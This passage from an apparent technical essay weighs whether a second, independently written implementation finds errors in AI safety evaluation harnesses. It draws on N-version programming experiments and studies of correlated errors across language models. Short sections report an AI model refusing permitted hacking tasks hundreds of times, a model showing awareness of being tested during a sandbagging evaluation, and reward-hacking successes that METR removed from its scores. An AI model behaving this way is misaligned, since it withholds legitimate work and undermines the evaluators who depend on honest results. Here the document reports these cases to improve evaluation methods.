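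Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by different methods, A and B, that find different inputs difficult:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If each method has the failure rates in the example above, but a different 1% of inputs is difficult for each, the chance that both programs fail falls to about 0.000011. That is less than a third of what it would be if the failures were independent, and the second program is right on 99.8% of the inputs where the first fails.

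Bishop describes a later study of PODS that switched faults on and off in pairs and found negative correlation, with some pairs coinciding far less often than independence predicts. In these pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never both fail on the same input. The same would be true of a scorer that sometimes misses harmful answers but never flags harmless ones, paired with a scorer that has the opposite weakness. A team could try to achieve this by choosing a second method with different weaknesses. Using a different programming language is probably not enough, since van der Meulen found only a small extra benefit from mixing C, C++ and Pascal.

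### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics, a group at UCLA, said that their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software, had given different results. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults can't settle the question, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published failure rates or tested for independence.

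A larger NASA experiment did test for independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by Eckhardt and colleagues (1991), describes twenty versions of an aerospace program written by sixty programmers from four universities. The programmers used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of Knight and Leveson's critics was among the researchers, but the results were again inconsistent with independence. According to Bishop, a majority vote among three of the programs failed, on average, only about a quarter as often as a single program. Many versions contained nearly identical mistakes. Two dissimilar faults also caused many joint failures, because both were in the code for detecting broken sensors and tended to take effect when a sensor's status changed.

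Critics also objected that Knight and Leveson's process was casual, with student programmers and an acceptance test of only 200 inputs. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had used students too, and that the programs in their own experiment failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment (though the UCLA experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs). The students had also tested their programs before submitting them. The participant with the most experience of real-time software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson added that more testing might not remove shared faults, because the people who write the tests can make the same mistakes as the programmers.

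The critics also complained that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were small by industry standards and that UCLA's specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. In their view, those prescriptions made the six UCLA designs practically identical.

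The critics were right that a stricter process can reduce faults. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment in which coordinators sent every correction of the specification to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. No specification faults remained after acceptance testing, and the programs had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines, compared with about 3 in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But programs with fewer faults can still fail together, and none of the critics' evidence showed that a better process makes failures independent.

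### Several versions or one good one

Les Hatton, who had compared the seismic packages, accepted that programs fail together. He still argued in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality, with a majority vote, would be more reliable than a single excellent program that cost as much as all three. He expected the advantage to grow as the individual programs improved. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his argument and tests it.

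Knight and Leveson's own data support the idea that voting helps. On average, a single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs and a vote among three programs failed on about 0.0037%, a 19-fold improvement. Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs one at a time and recalculating the improvement. It fell to 7-fold with four programs removed, then rose unevenly to 92-fold with 15 removed. The overall trend still matched Hatton's prediction.

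The NASA data show the opposite. The researchers tested those programs under six conditions, with different simulated sensor failures. In the two conditions where single programs failed most, on 0.6% and 2.9% of inputs, voting reduced failures 64-fold and 12-fold. In the other four, where single programs failed on less than 0.05% of inputs, voting reduced failures only 2-fold to 5-fold. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that joint failures can become either more or less of a problem as programs improve, and that it is very hard to predict which will happen.

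Hatton's claim about cost therefore depends on the project. It also assumes a vote among three programs, whereas comparison can work with two.

### Thousands of programs for one specification

Researchers can't measure θ(x) well with only 20 or 27 programs. Van der Meulen found many more at the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid, where people from around the world submit solutions to programming problems. By May 2004 it had about 2.5 million submissions for around 1,500 problems. He analysed more than sixty of the problems. To keep the programs separate, he used only each author's first submission that was not completely wrong. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) reports a related analysis of 36,123 programs for a single specification.

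For one problem, which asks for a calculation over all the numbers between two given endpoints, 13,575 authors submitted programs, and 8,069 of the first submissions were incorrect. Van der Meulen grouped the incorrect programs by exactly which inputs they failed on and what they returned. He found 1,012 groups, but only a few were common. The most important fault appeared in 3,585 programs, or 26% of the total. These programs did not allow for the larger endpoint coming first and returned 0 when it did.

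If one programmer has made this mistake, there is a 26% chance that another programmer chosen at random has made it too. A second program would therefore expose it about three times out of four, if some of the test inputs put the larger number first. A mistake shared by a minority of programmers can invalidate any calculation based on independence, even though most second versions would still expose it.

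Across all the problems, van der Meulen found that when individual programs were fairly reliable, two programs failed together on average about a hundred times less often than one program failed. This is a large gain, but much smaller than independence predicts. If a program fails on 1 input in 10,000, for example, an independent partner would make undetected failures 10,000 times rarer. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, perhaps because they contained many different mistakes. As he removed the worst programs, the remaining failures became more correlated.

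This suggests that a second implementation is especially useful early on, when the first still contains careless errors of many kinds. Later, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that other programmers also make. The harnesses behind published safety claims have usually had some testing, so they may already be at the later stage.

The Online Judge is an imperfect guide to evaluation software. The programs were short, and most of the programmers were probably students. Some submitted the same program from two accounts, but van der Meulen found that this mostly duplicated correct solutions and would change his results only slightly. A bigger limitation is that he chose problems with exactly one correct output and inputs that a computer could generate easily. This left few problems that involve processing text, as most scorers do.

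### Coincident failures and disagreement

One critic, Avizienis's former student Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if the programs gave different wrong answers. He argued that the system would give a wrong result only if the wrong answers were similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer when it needs one has failed. They were right about voting in a missile interceptor, but Joseph's point is useful when programs are compared to find bugs, because different wrong answers still reveal a problem.

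On the Online Judge, for example, some programmers forgot that the larger endpoint might come first. When it did, some of their programs returned 0 and others returned 1. A vote between one program of each kind and a correct program would have no majority, but comparing any two of the three would reveal the problem.

Comparison also needs fewer good programs than voting does. If each program has probability p of containing no faults, and faults in one program make faults in another no more likely, the chance that at least two out of three are free of faults is p²(3 − 2p). For a pair, the chance that at least one is free of faults is 1 − (1 − p)², and one such program is enough to create a disagreement whenever the other fails. Bishop gives these figures:

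| Chance that each program has no faults | At least two of three have no faults | At least one of two has no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 84% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The figures for pairs will be too high if programmers tend to share faults. Even so, many systems with a safe fallback have relied on pairs. Knight and Leveson mention that the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls disconnected if two programs disagreed by too much, and that a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed.

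Susan Brilliant and John Knight examined testing by comparison in an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). After the launch experiment, they thought comparison would be a dangerous way to test critical software, but they changed their minds when they looked at individual faults. Two faults very rarely caused identical failures on exactly the same set of inputs. More often, they caused the same wrong answer on some inputs and separate failures on others.

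They measured this with an overlap ratio, r, which is the share of a fault's failures that the other version hides by giving the same wrong answer. If the fault causes a failure on a share p of inputs, comparison reveals it on at least (1 − r)p of them. Finding it therefore takes, in the worst case, an average of 1/(1 − r) times as many tests as it would with an oracle:

- r = 0.5: 2 times as many
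- r = 0.9: 10 times as many
- r = 0.98: 50 times as many
- r = 1: comparison never finds it

The worst case assumes that the other version's fault never shows up on its own. If it does, someone can fix it, which exposes the failures it was hiding. For example, version 20 of the launch program hid some or all of version 8's 323 failures, but it also failed on 613 inputs where version 8 was right. Comparing the two would have revealed those 613 failures. If fixing them also removed the cause of version 20's other failures, version 8 alone would then have failed on all 323 inputs.

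In a later repetition of PODS, the researchers analysed all three programs whenever they disagreed, and repeated the tests after each repair. Bishop reports that this exposed 31 of 33 faults. Further comparisons revealed a shared fault in the finished programs that the researchers had regarded as perfect. It was there because an acceptance test was wrong.

Brilliant and Knight's results are too optimistic for safety evaluations in two ways. They assume that testers can keep generating new inputs, whereas an evaluation usually has a fixed set of questions. Each launch program also produced 241 values, so two programs that failed together could still differ in at least one value. Two yes-or-no scorers that fail on the same question must give the same wrong answer, so r is the share of one scorer's failures on which the other also fails.

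In the worked example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, that share is about 42%, so comparison would need at most 1.7 times as many tests as an oracle would. But if the error comes from a single misreading that half of all programmers make, r is close to 1 whenever both authors make it, and more questions of the same kind won't reveal the error.

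## The view that other checks find more

Writing an evaluation twice takes time that the same people could spend checking the first version in other ways. Knight and Leveson raised this objection to N-version programming, which they said would not be their first choice for making software safer. They knew of only one university experiment on the method that had examined whether the money would be better spent elsewhere, for example on more sophisticated testing or on formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification).

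### Five methods on the same programs

That experiment was Leveson's own work with Timothy Shimeall. Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, took eight versions of a program and looked at which faults each of five methods found:

- Voting: the majority vote used in N-version programming.
- Run-time assertions: programmers add checks that raise an alarm while the program runs, for example if a percentage goes above 100.
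- Testing: write tests from the specification, then add more for parts of the code that the first tests did not reach.
- Code reading: work out what each small piece of code does, build these up into a description of the whole program, and compare that with the specification.
- Data-flow analysis: software searches the code, without running it, for suspicious uses of data, such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value.

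*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis from the University of California at Irvine, covers the same five methods and reports that most of the faults were found by only one of them. It concludes that voting is no substitute for testing, because a vote among untested programs may not improve the results enough for a system that must be reliable.

Testing did not make up for the weakness of voting either. Voting is most likely to give a wrong result when faults make several versions fail together, and Knight and Leveson report that even extensive testing was unlikely to find such faults in Shimeall and Leveson's experiment.

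These results support using several methods, but they don't show that any of the other methods finds more bugs than a second implementation. Experiments on small programs disagree about whether code reading finds more faults than testing. The 1991 experiment also measured voting, and a team that investigates every disagreement can learn more from the same programs.

*Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that the value of combining fault detection methods depends on how good each method is and how much the faults they miss overlap. Its model is closely related to models of programs that fail together, but deals with missed faults instead of failures.

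Suppose a team already compares two implementations, a check that misses half of all faults, and can add only one more check. The first candidate misses 40% of faults, all of which the comparison also misses, so 40% of faults survive both checks. The second candidate misses 60% of faults overall but only 40% of those that the comparison misses, so 20% of faults survive both checks. The second candidate is the better addition, even though it misses more faults on its own.

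### Reading what the model did

Several newer checks start from the transcript, the full log of a model's messages, tool calls and tool outputs in one attempt at a task. The UK AI Security Institute tried this on its own private hacking tests. Nine models, released by two developers between February 2024 and May 2025, attempted each of 71 tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. An attempt ended when the model submitted the correct flag, filled its context window (the text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

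The scores looked reasonable. They rose steadily with release date, and the newest models from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

The researchers then read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noticed that one model, which they call B4, kept refusing. They plotted the length of every transcript and found that about 30% of B4's were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

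A faithful second harness would have reproduced this result. It would have sent B4 the same instructions and received much the same refusals, and its scorer would have correctly recorded each one as a failure because it didn't match the flag. A harness that allowed only three submissions, like the one in the Inspect tutorial, would have ended those attempts sooner but recorded the same failures. The original scorer had no bug, but it would have been an error to cite the failures as evidence that B4 lacked the skill.

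A less faithful reimplementation might have exposed the problem by accident. The institute does not publish its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, so an outsider would have had to write a new one. If B4 had refused less often under the new wording, the two scores might have differed enough for someone to ask why. The researchers did not test whether different wording would have exposed the problem.

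The institute counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so the effect of the refusals on B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. If B4 refused 30% of attempts at random, each task still had seven real attempts on average, and the chance that B4 refused all ten attempts at a given task was 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all the refusals were on the same tasks, B4 never tried 30% of the tasks and could not have scored above 70%. The refusals were probably somewhat concentrated. The researchers plotted one attempt at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 barely used its programming tools in seven of those attempts.

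The transcripts also showed models giving up. One wrote a long message that began "My dearest friend" and explained that the obstacle was insurmountable. Two others hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the testers had set it to "high". If the harness had failed to switch reasoning on, an independently written harness might have done so, and the scores might have differed. But counting the models' reasoning tokens revealed the problem without a second harness.

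This kind of check is fairly cheap when a language model does most of the reading. The researchers had GPT-4.1 search each message for one statement at a time, such as a refusal. Searching 90 transcripts for one statement cost about £30. Searching all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 at that rate, but probably less, because the 90 were all failed attempts that had used the full token budget.

Reading would also have a good chance of exposing the invented apology rule. The faulty scorer labels 465 of the 500 answers safe, and 15 of those give harmful instructions after an apology. Someone who reads 50 of the 465 at random has about an 82% chance of seeing at least one of the 15. If half of all programmers would write the same rule, a second scorer has only a 50% chance of exposing it. Reading is much less likely to catch rare errors. If the scorer had mislabelled only one answer, a sample of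 50 would include it about 11% of the time, whereas a correct second scorer would always label it differently.

The choice of transcripts also affects what a reader finds. The institute's researchers started with failed attempts, which is a poor way to find successes the scorer should have rejected. They gave GPT-4.1 one message at a time, without the models' tool calls or hidden reasoning, and only spot-checked its answers.

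Reading a model's hidden reasoning can change how its score should be interpreted. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored between 99.6% and 100%, and any correct scorer would have reported the same. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it knew it was in an alignment test, compared with none in a version without the threat. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test. Few outsiders could run this check because it requires access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI has given to METR and Apollo.

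### Reviewing suspicious successes

A model can also pass a task without doing the work the task was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR checks for it. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs. Several people then examine the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary before METR calculates the model's time horizon.

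This review can greatly change the result. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. A second harness with the same tasks and scoring rules would have counted those successes too, so it would probably also have produced an estimate close to 13 hours.

The method's weakness is that people review only what the language models, keywords or staff have flagged. A shortcut that all three miss stays in the score, much as an error shared by two scorers does when researchers read only the cases on which the scorers disagree. Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

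### Tests with a known answer

Testers usually have no independent way to know what a real model should score, but they can build an artificial agent and work out its correct score in advance. An agent that does nothing or refuses everything should fail every hacking task, and a script that submits the correct flag should always pass. If one of these known-answer controls gets a different score, the tasks, the scorer or the code that connects them has a fault.

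A more elaborate control agent would copy every file it can open into its answer. With a scorer like the Inspect tutorial's, which accepts the flag anywhere in an answer, this agent would pass any task that left the flag in a readable file. OpenAI lists hidden answer files among the faults that testers should routinely look for. In a similar check, the UK AI Security Institute searched its transcripts for attempts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken scorer. It found none.

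Controls would not have revealed B4's refusals. A control agent that refuses everything should score zero on a hacking test, and the institute's harness would have given it zero. At most, that result would have reminded testers that a low score can mean refusal or inability.

Controls could miss the fault in the apology rule too. The scorer would correctly give a compliance rate of 0% to a dummy model that always refuses and 100% to one that always gives the harmful instructions straight away, so it would appear to work. Only a dummy that apologises first and then gives the instructions would expose the fault, and a programmer who had thought of that case probably wouldn't have written the rule.

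Known-answer controls are more promising for calculations, where it is easy to invent data with a definite answer. To check METR's curve fitting, someone could generate artificial passes and fails for an agent with a time horizon of two hours, then see whether the code returns roughly two hours. This would test the calculation without reimplementing it.

### Statistical signs of a bad question

When many models have answered the same questions, the pattern of right and wrong answers can point to faulty questions. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that starts with a table of models and questions, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. If the average score measures a single ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do better on each question. The method flags questions where they don't.

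Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% overall. On one question, the two weakest models are marked right and the three strongest are marked wrong. Let x be a model's overall score and y its result on that question, with means of 70 and 0.4. The correlation is:

r = Σ(x − 70)(y − 0.4) / √(Σ(x − 70)² × Σ(y − 0.4)²) = −30 / √(1,000 × 1.2) ≈ −0.87

A strong negative correlation like this could mean that the answer key is wrong and the best models are losing marks for correct answers. The Stanford researchers used this measure and two others based on how questions correlate with each other. A language model can then examine the question, the official answer and several models' responses, and suggest what is wrong. Human experts make the final decision.

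The researchers tested the statistics on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. People had already identified 88 of these questions as flawed. All three statistics found more of the flawed questions than two simpler methods, but none found them all, and each flagged a different set. The researchers then applied the method to nine benchmarks, some of them about safety, and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where it worked best, 84% of those questions were flawed. The flaws included some that any harness using the same data would repeat, such as a scanning error that turned a Thai 7 into a 3.

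Some of the faults were in the scorer. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid as scored on HELM, a public leaderboard, roughly 28 of them because of grading errors. For example, a scorer that accepts only "4" marks "$4.00" wrong. Such errors can badly distort a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest on GSM8K to second place after the researchers revised the benchmark. A second scorer could also have exposed these errors if its author had handled currency and decimals differently.

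The method needs results from many models, which a new safety test won't have. It also assumes that the whole test measures one thing. In a test that mixes questions about weapons with questions about hacking, a model may be cautious about one subject and careless about the other, so a good question could look suspicious. And because the method looks for questions that don't fit the rest, it could miss an error like the apology rule, which affects a model's answers to many questions.

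Finding faults does not guarantee that anyone will fix them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) that benchmark developers' reactions had been "mixed". Most accepted that they needed more reliable measurements, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

### The case for a second version all the same

Supporters of reimplementation can reply that most of these checks work only if someone already suspects a particular problem. A person has to decide to search for refusals, choose the keywords that flag a run, or imagine an agent that apologises before it complies. Comparison doesn't require anyone to suspect the right fault, because when the second programmer does something differently, the disagreement shows where to look. Reimplementation isn't the only check with this advantage, since the institute's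 researchers discovered B4's refusals by reading failed attempts without looking for a particular problem.

A second reply concerns the aggregation code, which turns individual scores into a published figure. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements. Regularization is a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Nobody could have found the mistake by reading transcripts, because the fitting happens after the scorer has marked every run. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so another programmer could repeat the calculation without paying to run any models. Artificial data with a known time horizon might also have exposed the mistake, but someone would have had to think of that test.

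Even here, a second version could repeat the error. Some widely used statistical libraries apply regularization by default, so two programmers who both forgot to turn it off would get the same wrong curve.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports figures that support both sides. Comparing versions two at a time could have eliminated about 90% of the faults in that study. Seven faults, less than 12% of the total, appeared in similar form in more than one place, and comparing five versions at a time could have caught four of them. However, most of the seven were trivial mistakes that proper testing would easily have found. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

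A team that wrote a second implementation before doing ordinary testing would do a lot of work to find some very simple mistakes. But after ordinary testing, the remaining errors may be the ambiguities that are hardest for any method to catch, including reimplementation.

### Where the three views part

People who expect a second version to expose errors, people who expect it to repeat them and people who would spend the money on other checks disagree about four questions:

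- How often do separate authors make the same mistake? The compiler tests suggest that it is rare and the missile-launch programs that it is common, but neither resembles a short scorer.
- Which errors can a second version reach? It can reach a faulty calculation, but it will usually reproduce B4's refusals or GPT-5.4's shortcuts.
- Will anyone notice when two versions disagree? Small differences are easy to dismiss as chance.
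- What does each check cost? A language model can search 90 long transcripts for refusals for about £30, while a second harness needs someone to write it, debug it and investigate every difference.

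## Whether AI-written reimplementations fail independently

Cost is a weaker objection to a second implementation now that AI coding agents can write one. A coding agent is a language model that can write, run and repair programs with little supervision. In *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), having an agent write a set of checks for one software requirement cost an average of $0.43 to $1.79. A whole evaluation harness would cost more, but probably far less than paying a programmer to write it.

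AI models make reimplementation cheaper, but they again raise the question of whether separate authors make the same mistakes. Companies train their models on much of the same public text and code, so two models' mistakes may be less independent than two students' were.

### The launch program with AI authors

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-launch experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 23 models in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples, the function for comparing decimal numbers and a short description of the task, but no hints about which algorithms to use.

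As in 1986, each program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program.

Twenty-seven of the 48 AI-written programs never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so some models may have seen solutions during training. Still, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the overlap, because one program that failed on 10,469 inputs accounts for about 85 of the expected 115. Among the 17 Rust programs, about five joint failures would be expected, and there were 419.

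Most of the overlap came from one geometry error, which affected two of the 15 launch conditions. Both conditions check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90°. For example, a circle of radius 2 contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program with the error reports that they don't.

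The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. Codex was the only agent system whose accepted programs never failed. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, but the circle error looks more like a plain mistake, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer. A condition about angles was a better example of ambiguity. Programs could measure an angle from either side with the same result in exact arithmetic, but the specification's allowance for rounding treats the two measurements differently. Some programs therefore disagreed with the reference when an angle was very close to the limit.

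Ron and colleagues also tested voting in every possible group of three of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Their published counts suggest that voting did little about the main fault. The counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The number of groups containing at least two of those 18 is:

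(153 × 30) + 816 = 5,406

Another 46 groups contain two programs that shared ten other failures, which brings the total to 5,452, exactly the number of groups that failed at least once. So the circle error was in 38% of the single programs and still decided the vote in 31% of the groups. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average would have fallen only from about 173 to about 123.

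### What the results mean for comparing two versions

Comparison gets more out of the same programs. The 21 faulty programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If a team starts with a random faulty program and picks a second from the other 47, the chance that the second has an identical pattern of failures is:

(2 × 121) / (21 × 47) ≈ 24.5%

In the other three-quarters of cases, exactly one of the two programs is right on at least one input, so comparing their outputs on all million inputs would show a disagreement.

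The chance that a second program repeats the first one's fault depends heavily on the fault. If the first program has the circle error, 17 of the other 47 programs have it too, so a second program picked at random from those 47 would repeat it 36% of the time. Another program failed only on inputs where all the others were right, so comparing it with any of them would have exposed its fault.

These figures may overstate how many failures a comparison would miss, because two programs that fail on the same input can still differ in some of their 241 output values. But programs that use the same wrong formula probably give the same wrong output, though the published counts aren't enough to confirm this.

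Test size matters even more here. The circle error affected about 420 inputs in a million. The chance that a test with 500 random inputs includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.00042)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

The second author also has to avoid the error, which happens 64% of the time, so comparing the two programs on 500 inputs would find it about 12% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, the figure rises to about 63%. Using more would hardly help, because the remaining risk is that both authors made the same mistake. The 200-input acceptance test had only an 8% chance of catching the error in any one program, which explains why so many faulty programs passed.

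An error that rare in a scorer would hardly change a published result. Teams can also go beyond the evaluation's own questions by having an agent write thousands of artificial answers, including some that apologise and then comply, and running both scorers on all of them. Targeted cases like these can expose an error sooner than random ones. For example, one well-chosen triangle would have exposed the circle error faster than 1,000 random triangles.

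### Twelve models and 224 problems

The launch program is a single problem, and others might give different results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. For each problem, they asked twelve models for five programs in every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, or about 200,000 programs in all. They discarded the 41% that failed basic tests. Another 19% passed the basic tests but failed some of the others.

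If two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ out of T tests do so independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that, compared with 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Part of that difference may come from the number of tests. Each problem had about 20 edge cases and only ten ordinary tests, and the same degree of overlap is easier to detect with more tests.

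Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

share achieved = (reliability with voting − average for one program) / (reliability if independent − average for one program)

Suppose single programs are reliable 80% of the time, independent failures would let voting raise this to 90%, and voting actually raises it to 84.3%. The share achieved is then 0.43, which is the figure they found for three programs. Five programs did hardly better, at 0.44. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt:

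| | Same for all three programs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The best pairing of models reached 0.59 with three programs. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

Comparing programs can expose mistakes even when voting scores poorly. The researchers read about 650 of the partly correct programs and found that many had the same underlying mistake even when they failed different tests. On one problem about how values are arranged on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most failed because they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored the layout. Any two programs with different patterns disagree on at least one test, so comparing them would have exposed the shared mistake.

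Some of the other shared failures weren't silent. On one problem, many programs used a slow method where a direct formula was available, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, programs used too much memory and crashed. Such failures are a serious problem for a vote, but a tester would notice them without a second version. The 0.43 therefore doesn't measure the share of silent bugs that a second version would catch.

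The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also older and weaker than today's best. They wrote each program in response to a prompt, whereas a coding agent can run its program and fix it. Ron and colleagues used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but newer ones have since replaced those too.

### Whether better models share fewer errors

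In the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Research on multiple-choice questions seems to point the other way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models on one public leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had made them.

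The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Stronger models are less often wrong at the same time, but when both are wrong, they may be more likely to give the same wrong answer. A pair of strong models could therefore leave fewer hidden errors overall, even if comparing their outputs exposes a smaller share of the cases where both are wrong.

Using models from different companies is a weak safeguard on its own. On that leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Some models with no publicly known connection gave almost identical wrong answers.

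For yes-or-no decisions, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

One study tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within a family. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

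Suppose two scorers each miss 10% of harmful answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 4.2% of harmful answers. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second scorer that misses only 5% reduces it to 2.9%. In this example, a more accurate second scorer from the same family is a better choice than one from a different family that still misses 10%.

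Adding more models has limits as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

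Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. With two models, the formula gives about 1.4 votes. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" were answers that a minority of people also gave.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 29. Comparing their answers would still have revealed a problem on the other 22, because the wrong answers differed.

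*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, and its results show a similar difference between voting and comparison. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. To benefit from this, someone would have had to investigate every question on which the models disagreed.

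The chance that every model gets the same question wrong also depends on the subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models failed on 5.2% of the questions in a mathematics test, but each of 130 questions from GPQA-Diamond was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

### Using a different model to check the work

Code review offers more direct evidence about choosing a second author. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors. One such review and one by a different model, GPT-5.4, together found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different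 models. The records also lack the raw output of the original model's reviews, which makes that part of the comparison less certain.

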